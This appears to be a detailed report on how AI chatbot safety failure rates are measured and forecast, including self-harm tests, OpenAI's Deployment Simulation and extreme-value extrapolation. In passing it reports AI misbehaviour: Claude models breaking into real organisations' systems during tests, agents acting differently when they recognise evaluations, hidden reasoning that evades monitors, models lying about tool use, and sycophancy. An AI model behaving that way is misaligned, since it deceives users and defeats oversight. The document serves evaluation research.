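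The same goes for the crisis banner, which directs users to helplines. In its protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic describes the automated detection behind the banner as part of its consumer app. Someone who writes the same message in another company's product may see no banner unless that company has built one. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out that many more products run on the large developers' models than the developers sell themselves. They left other companies' products out of the primer, so its account of current safeguards applies mainly to the best-known chatbots.

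An operator can also be wrong about whether a safeguard is in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations from test environments that Anthropic and its testing partner wrongly believed had no internet access.

Even the rate with the safeguard on can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic reported Fable 5's failure rate on single harmful requests in claude.ai as 1.49% in its July 2026 card for Opus 5 and 0.46% in its September card. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests. But the rate without a system prompt was 3.06% in both cards, so changes to the system prompt may also have contributed. To use the formula, a reader needs both rates from the same round of testing.

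### From one message to a whole conversation

Many tests consist of single messages, while real users have conversations. In a late 2025 post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported three tests of how its models respond to people who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. It ran all three without a system prompt.

In the single-message test, the model received one invented message with no earlier conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the messages that involved clear risk. The multi-turn test used longer conversations, and Opus 4.5 handled 86% of the scenarios appropriately. The last test used real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. An older Claude model had written the earlier replies, some of them poor, and the newer model had to continue as though those replies were its own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these conversations.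 The table gives the corresponding failure rates for Opus 4.5 and two other models.

| Model | Single message | Multi-turn conversation | Continued real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 2.8% | 44% | 64% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% | 22% | 27% |
| Opus 4.5 | 1.4% | 14% | 9% |

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, which explains some of the increase between the first two columns. If Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4% of replies independently, about 11 replies would be enough for 14% of conversations to contain a failure. But the same calculation gives 19 replies for Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for Opus 4.1. If the models had conversations of similar length, the number of replies can't fully explain the increase.

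The standard for failure also changed between the tests. In the longer conversations, Anthropic checked whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing, so a harmless reply could still count as a failure. The situations also varied more in severity than the clear-risk messages in the first test. The failure rates of 1.4% and 14% therefore do not mean that Opus 4.5 was ten times as dangerous in long conversations.

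The last column is not a deployed failure rate either, although it looks closest to real use. The conversations came only from users who pressed the feedback button, and Anthropic chose ones in which users had expressed distress. The company also warns that the test measures how well a new model recovers from an older model's mistakes, not how well it would do from the start. The real conversations were not always harder than the invented ones, since Opus 4.1 did worse on them but Opus 4.5 did better.

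The same post contains an even sharper contrast for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In long simulated conversations, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, each scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when they continued older real conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10%, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for containing a sycophantic reply, so some presumably needed no correction, and the 10% does not imply a 90% failure rate. Anthropic still accepts that the result leaves significant room for improvement, which readers would not have guessed from the simulated scores alone.

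Newer models show the same pattern for self-harm, and Anthropic has since tested them with the claude.ai system prompt as well. The failure rates below come from the cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, with Anthropic's margins of error in percentage points.

| Model | Single message, no system prompt | Multi-turn, no system prompt | Multi-turn, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.72% | 39% (±10) | 15% (±7) |
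| Sonnet 5 | 1.20% | 37% (±10) | 10% (±6) |
| Opus 5 | 0.72% | 31% (±9) | 10% (±9) |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.70% | 40% (±14) | 6% (±7) |

These models have nearly the same failure rates on the single-message test, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 had no failures on it on claude.ai. A company that relied on that test when building a support chatbot through the API would have a poor idea of how often the chatbot fails in long conversations. In those conversations, the system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's failure rate from 40% to 6%.

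Extra replies alone can hardly explain Fable 5.1's 40%, since at 0.7% per reply it would take more than 70 of them. Anthropic's reviewers found behaviour that may help explain it better. The model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. In conversations about self-harm, it sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or agreed with a user's fears about seeking help. These replies still discouraged self-harm and pointed the user towards human support, but Anthropic considers the statements undesirable in any context.

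Opus 4.5 had a multi-turn failure rate of 14%, but Anthropic has since revised its tests, so the newer figures don't show that Claude has become worse. Anthropic says Opus 5.5's mental health results were comparable to those of Opus 5. Fable 5.1 had a successor after ten weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Independent clinicians have also found that a model's behaviour can change during a conversation. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client made seven statements, each revealing a new risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The therapists put the statements into their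 own words and then judged each reply, 829 in all, against a clinical checklist that covered, for example, whether the reply named the risk and invited the person to keep talking.

As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite further conversation, which is the opposite of what clinicians recommend. A test that checked only for dangerous information would not detect this failure, and neither would a test of single messages. The study can't separate the effect of conversation length from that of growing risk, because every new message also added a risk factor. Judd and colleagues caution that their rates may not apply to other models, and note that they tried only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors.

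Some risks only become clear over time. OpenAI describes recognising them as a difficult, long-term challenge because the signals can be subtle and spread over many messages. A filter that checks each message separately could pass each one as harmless and miss the danger.

### Live traffic, clinicians and automated tests

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports results from both tests and live use for the same update to GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers or rating replies. OpenAI counted a reply as a failure if it did not fully comply with the company's written guidelines for sensitive conversations.

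OpenAI measured the change in three ways. It estimated how far the failure rate had fallen in live traffic, asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations, and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each subject area.

| Subject | Fall in failure rate, live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Failure rate in automated tests, before and after |
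|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 73% to 8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 23% to 9% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% to 3% |

The automated results amount to falls of 89%, 61% and 94%, so the improvement for psychosis and mania was 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the method. Some of this spread arises because the clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two methods compared it with an earlier version of GPT-5. OpenAI also used the same kind of written guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, which may have made the automated gains larger than those a clinician would see. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of ratings.

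For suicide and self-harm, the failure rate fell by 65% in live traffic and by 61% in the automated tests. This similarity is weak evidence that the tests predict real use, because the tests measured only the model. OpenAI attributes the live improvement to both the new model and additional safeguards, such as having begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

The live figures also don't include the starting failure rate, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The only absolute failure rates in the table come from the automated tests, and OpenAI warns that those rates do not represent average traffic. It chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so that the models would not score close to 100% and further progress would remain visible. The earlier GPT-5's 73% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that it mishandled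 nearly three quarters of real conversations about psychosis or mania.

OpenAI gives absolute figures for how often at-risk conversations occur. It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. These percentages measure how often users show such signs, not how often ChatGPT fails when they do. OpenAI stresses that the figures may change materially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when cases are so rare.

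Multiplying the share of messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts by the test failure rate would probably overestimate the number of bad replies in use, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. A million messages would include about 500 with such signs, and the test's 9% failure rate would give 45 bad replies. The calculation needs a failure rate for ordinary at-risk messages, which OpenAI did not publish.

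Conversation length mattered less in OpenAI's results than in Anthropic's. OpenAI estimates that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on a separate set of long conversations, which it had also selected because they were likely to produce failures. The two companies used different conversations and standards, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT handled long conversations better than Claude.

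### Inputs that testers do not foresee

A test can include only the situations that its designers think of. Anthropic's single-message tests cover Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, so they provide no direct evidence about users who write in Portuguese or Swahili. Saltz and Leibowicz focused on English because most research on AI and suicide prevention is in English, but they note that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries. If a model responds worse in the languages of those countries, a test in English will give too low a failure rate.

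Simulated users may also be clearer than real ones. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model then writes that user's messages. In Judd and colleagues' study, every client revealed seven risk factors in seven statements. A real person in danger may reveal none of them, so a model that responds perfectly to every disclosure in a test can still fail that person. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past behaviour is the strongest predictor of suicide, but that most AI systems have no access to a user's history.

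Deliberate attackers also adapt, so a defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may do much worse against them.

Evaluation awareness can also make safety training look more effective than it is. Suppose an AI agent secretly breaks a rule in 10% of tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured failure rate is 8%. The developer then trains the agent to follow the rule. The training doesn't change how the agent behaves when it takes a task to be real, but the agent now recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate falls to 2%, and the developer would conclude the training had removed three quarters of the failures. In real use, where the agent takes every task to be real, the rate would still be 10%.

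A before-and-after comparison is therefore convincing only if the tester also checks whether the agent has become better at recognising tests. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the agent's written reasoning, but finding none doesn't prove that the agent was unaware of the test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

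## Can the deployed rate be forecast before release?

A developer about to replace one chatbot model with another already has users' conversations with the old one. OpenAI uses these conversations in Deployment Simulation, a method it published in June 2026. The new model writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader counts how often that reply is bad. Because the conversations are sampled at random, difficult ones are about as common in the test as in real traffic.

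About half of OpenAI's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate it later measured, but one was too low by a factor of 21. The method also can't measure behaviours that are too rare to appear in the sample. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to forecast the rates of those behaviours by extrapolating from how close a model comes to failing. Both methods forecast how a model will behave. To forecast the effect of a filter or other intervention, a developer needs more information, above all the intervention's coverage.

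### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from the old model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
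3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader check each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast. Freeze the grader's instructions and the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Freezing the forecast prevents the developer from adjusting it to fit the outcome. Using the same grader for the forecast and the later measurement makes the comparison fair, but it hides any mistakes the grader makes both times. Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000 replies in both the simulation and real use, and the grader detects only half of the cases. The forecast and the later measurement will both be 10 per 100,000. A successful forecast therefore predicts what the grader will count, which may differ from the true rate.

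Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, held with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about using a tool. The researchers excluded business customers, API traffic, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts may not hold for that traffic.

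The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

### How close the forecasts came

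OpenAI's summary of its own work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5x. The error is the larger of the forecast and deployed rates divided by the smaller. If the deployed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 per 100,000 are both off by 1.5x.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, chosen to include the best and the worst. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

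| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0x |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0x |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2x |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3x |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5x |
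| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0x |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21x |

The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive, because the rate more than tripled between the two models and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. A developer with that forecast could have investigated the problem before release.

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three new models), the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecaster who merely repeated the rates from older models would probably also get a high correlation, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model.

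It is harder to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tested this for disallowed content because OpenAI already had another test to compare with the simulation. This test, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

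The difference is large, but it rests on few cases. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. A test that every model passes perfectly can't predict a change. But without those three cases, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 was the only model whose outcomes the researchers forecast before knowing them, and it accounts for just four of the 13 cases. The simulation was right in all four and Challenging Prompts in two.

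### The forecast of no change

A developer can also forecast the new model's rates without testing it, by assuming they will equal the old model's. Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than this assumption, but the data did not support it. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, though its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two thirds of the time.

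The score measured how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were correct, and a few common behaviours dominated the average. Without the forecast for made-up facts, the average would have favoured the simulation. An error in that forecast also shows how fragile such comparisons are. When the researchers registered their forecasts, they recorded GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which put the simulation slightly ahead (p = 0.20). They found the error after seeing the outcomes, corrected it and reported the corrected result, which was less favourable to the simulation.

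Williams and colleagues also corrected an error in the forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, which improved them. The simulation's forecasts were still closer for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation was closer than the forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5x, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Large changes matter most for a release decision, so the simulation is still useful. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so can't use the simulation only for those. It would be sensible to publish both forecasts, since reporting the old rate takes no extra work and lets readers see how much the simulation adds.

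### The worst miss and the floor

Calculator hacking is a form of dishonesty that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented the step to the user as a search. The rate measured for GPT-5.2 was 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about three times the rate for GPT-5.2.

Chance can't explain an error this large. In a sample of 200,000 replies, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would produce about 70 cases, while the forecast rate of 1.7 would produce three or four. Williams and colleagues write that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

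Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the audit in step 3. The researchers ran the audit in retrospect on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and it found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in the traffic they studied. Because it was common in GPT-5.1, finding it is only weak evidence that the audit would find a rarer behaviour.

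OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and often none, and a count of zero sets only an upper limit on the rate. In a product that handles a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below this rate could still occur almost 5,000 times a day. That may be tolerable for made-up searches but would not be for help with a biological weapon.

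### Simulation error and traffic shift

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users have begun to send different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these causes for GPT-5.4 by comparing three rates:

- the rate when GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, which was the forecast
- the rate when GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own traffic, which they could simulate only after release
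- the rate in GPT-5.4's real replies

The forecast and the second simulation used the same model and software, so any difference between them comes from the change in traffic. The real replies came from the same model and the same kind of traffic as the second simulation, so the simulation itself accounts for any difference between those two.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5x. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but confirming this requires comparing another round of forecasts with outcomes.

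The effect of the traffic may not stay small. All four models were versions of GPT-5 in the same product, and their users probably asked for similar things. A new tool or a much more capable model could attract requests that are rare in the old conversations. The rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week under a single model than it did between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks. The researchers sampled from a long period and later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better.

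The simulation also covers only one reply, so it doesn't show whether the new model would have handled the start of the conversation better or worse than the old one did. Anthropic's test with continued real conversations had the same limitation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but they did not test whether this holds for behaviours that build up slowly, such as emotional reliance.

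### Does the model notice that it is being tested?

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that they contain few clues that they are part of a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For six groups of conventional tests, including exam questions, programming tasks and tests for deceptive behaviour, the figure was 98.9% to 100%.

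A model may recognise something when asked without thinking about it while it works, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones and between 0.84% and 76% of conventional tests. The highest rates were in tests of deception and cheating, whose results evaluation awareness would distort most.

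These comparisons used GPT-5.2 on conversations from its own traffic. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference in style. But the gap between 5% and 99% is so wide that simulated conversations are very probably still much harder to recognise than conventional tests.

AI agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. An unreleased model that repeated a real task with real tools could delete files or leak data during the test. For a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another language model simulate the result of each tool call. At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated ending side by side picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original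 session, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates in these sessions were close to its real ones. Because the model and the sessions were the same, this comparison tests only how realistic the simulation is. A test of forecasting would compare the rates OpenAI predicted for GPT-5.5, which were higher in most categories, with GPT-5.5's actual rates in deployment.

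### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside a company can't use its private conversations, but they can use *WildChat*, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had three of the newer models continue 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT. The average error was 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

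That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but some errors were much larger than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the trial to five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and 95% of the forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the six behaviours most closely connected with agents and tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, so the data includes little that resembles an agent's work.

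Outsiders would also have to work without the model's private reasoning, which helps a grader decide whether the model knew that a statement was false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6x to 4.0x. But they generated the replies with all of OpenAI's safeguards in place. An outsider using the model through an API may not get all of ChatGPT's safeguards and could measure a different rate.

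Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer the same 10,000 WildChat prompts, and an OpenAI model judged the replies. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. This suggests that WildChat can rank models even where it can't give accurate rates. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that the rankings may agree because both mainly reflect common, minor failures rather than the dangerous ones Petri was built to find.

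### Extrapolating to behaviours that have not occurred yet

A model's replies to the same query vary, so a test that sends a dangerous query once may record a success even though the model might comply once in a thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that the model complies the query's *elicitation probability*. It measures the risk of a failure even if none occurs in the test.

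From these probabilities they forecast three quantities for a deployment with *n* queries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries. It indicates how reliably the most dangerous query works.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one of the *n* queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once.

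If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the elicitation probabilities, the formula for the last of these is

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

This is the earlier formula for at least one success in *K* attempts, except that each query has its own probability. Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, no single query is much use to an attacker, but the chance of at least one harmful reply across all of them is 63%.

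The difficulty is that the most dangerous of 100,000 queries will probably not be among the 1,000 in the test. Jones and colleagues estimate its elicitation probability from the most dangerous queries that are in the test. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with *p*, and it spreads out probabilities that are all close to zero. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of this share:

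log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, which gives the slope *a* and the intercept *b*. In a deployment with *n* queries, the highest score should be about the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives the forecast:

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*, and in terms of probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))).

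They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution whose upper tail has this shape. (Their paper prints the formula for *Q*(*n*) with the wrong sign in front of *b*, but the line before it leads to the version given here.)

Suppose in a test with 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%. A line through these two points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4. For 100,000 queries, log *n* is 11.5, so *Q* is about −1.36 and *p* is about 2%. The tester should therefore expect a query in use that elicits the behavior about once in 50 tries, although the worst query in the test did so only about once in 1,000.

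### How accurate the extrapolation is

Jones and colleagues tested the method by splitting large sets of queries into a small test set and a much larger set that stood in for deployment. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They calculated the probability that four Claude models would answer with a particular harmful sentence, or with its key word. For misaligned actions, they wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer that resists shutdown.

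They compared the method with a simpler one that assumes a log-normal distribution and fits it to all the test queries, not just the most dangerous ones. The table converts both methods' average errors into factors.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | about 50x | about 240x |
| Behaviour frequency, key word | about 6x | about 4,500x |
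| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | about 19x | about 330x |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned answer | 1.1x | 1.3x |

Jones and colleagues found that 72% of their forecasts for the harmful sentence were within a factor of ten of the truth. For the average error to be 50x, the other 28% would have to be off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so an error of that size might mean confusing one chance in a billion with one in a trillion. Accuracy improved with larger test sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten.

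The errors for misaligned answers are small partly because some probabilities were already near 100% in the test and couldn't rise much further. The average error was about 1.5x when no system prompt in the test had made the wrong answer more likely than the right one.

An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because it gives the developer false confidence. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of misuse forecasts and about 24% of forecasts for individual multiple-choice questions. The log-normal method underestimated it in 72% of misuse forecasts. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk. But a developer who treated its forecasts as upper limits would still be wrong in about a third of misuse cases.

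All of these results covered deployments of at most about 100,000 queries, except for aggregate risk, where the researchers reused queries to simulate up to 500,000. Popular chatbots answer far more than that every day. Jones and colleagues expect the same trend to continue, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

### When the test queries do not match the real ones

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues state both assumptions but don't test what happens when they fail.

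Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the method works only if the line stays straight all the way to the deployment scale and the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. They tested the first condition. If one query in 10,000 is of a particularly dangerous kind, a test with 1,000 queries will probably contain none, so the line will describe only the ordinary queries and the forecast will be too low.

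They demonstrated this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were particularly effective ones that an algorithm had optimised against that model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum had designed the game to make the forecast fail. Drawing the test prompts only from the mildest group made the mismatch worse and raised the forecast's squared error from 3.08 to 13.83.

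Their results with real prompts are more worrying because nobody had designed those prompts to defeat the method. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a forecast can be too low even when it is based on a random sample of real queries.

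Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by common measures of average difference and still have very different worst cases, because the worst cases make up a tiny share of the whole. So a developer who shows that test prompts resemble real traffic on average has not shown that a forecast of the worst query will hold.

Training a model so that its highest scores follow a straight line makes its worst failures easier to predict. In the password game, this training reduced the squared error of the predictions by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones.

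Two other papers extend the forecasting of rare behaviour, but neither resolves the problem of test queries that differ from deployment queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the worst-query risk for unseen queries, but it splits one set of 7,725 queries at random, so the test and deployment queries match by design. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of behaviours that are too rare for Deployment Simulation. The tester must explicitly state the assumed distribution of prompts, and the estimate applies to real users only as far as their prompts follow it.

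None of these experiments includes attackers who read a refusal and try something else. The optimised prompts in the password game come closest, and they were the ones the forecast missed.

### From a model's behaviour to an intervention's effect

Deployment Simulation forecasts the number of bad replies per 100,000, not the share of at-risk requests on which an intervention fails. If the simulated replies pass through the product's filters, as they did in Sheahan and Carroll's trial, the forecast covers the model and its safeguards together and doesn't show how much the safeguards contributed. To measure that, a developer has to replay the same conversations with the intervention on and off, then adjust for its coverage.

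Suppose such a simulation forecasts 10 harmful replies per 100,000 messages without the hypothetical filter and 1 with it. At 70% coverage, the earlier coverage formula gives a deployed rate of 3.7 per 100,000. If both simulated rates were wrong by OpenAI's median error of 1.5x in the same direction, the true rate would be either about 2.5 or about 5.6. A developer who wrongly assumed full coverage would forecast 1, which is too low by a factor of 3.7 and so a larger error than the simulation's typical 1.5x.

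Conversations from the old product may also be a poor guide to a new safeguard. If the old product closed the accounts of people who repeatedly asked for harmful things, its records contain few of their later attempts. A simulation based on those records would understate the need for a replacement for the account rule. A single simulated reply also can't show the effect of an intervention that works over time, such as a monitor that raises an alarm after several suspicious messages.

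Jones and colleagues' method can include a filter if the tester defines the elicitation probability as the chance that the model produces a harmful reply *and* the filter lets it through. The tester has to measure the two together because the filter's average miss rate may not hold for the most dangerous query. If that query produces a harmful reply 2% of the time and the filter misses 1% of harmful replies on average, multiplying the two gives 0.02%. But the query may be so unusual that the filter never catches the reply, in which case the risk is still 2%.

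A safeguard that covers only some queries lowers the average risk more than it lowers the risk from the worst query. In the earlier example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries was about 2%. If a perfect filter screens a random 70% of those queries, the expected number of harmful replies falls by 70%. But 30,000 queries still reach the model unscreened, and the same line gives about 1.1% for the worst of those, so the worst-query risk falls by less than half.

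Neither calculation allows for attackers who adapt to the intervention, because both start from earlier queries. Jones and colleagues suggest that the developer keep tracking the highest elicitation probability after release and revise the forecast as the queries change.

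## How can the deployed rate be measured from live traffic?

Once a product is in use, its operator can count failures instead of forecasting them. Nobody can read every conversation, so the operator draws a random sample of replies from live traffic, has a grader judge each one, and has people check some of the verdicts. The deployed rate is the share of sampled replies from a stated period that failed.

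A measured rate applies only to the kind of traffic sampled, so OpenAI's forecasts, which left out business customers, do not apply to those customers. The grader has to stay the same throughout, because switching to a stricter one would make the product appear to get worse. The people who check the grader need to see replies it passed as well as replies it flagged, or they will find its false alarms but not the failures it missed. The report also has to state the period measured, since rates can change from week to week even when the model stays the same.

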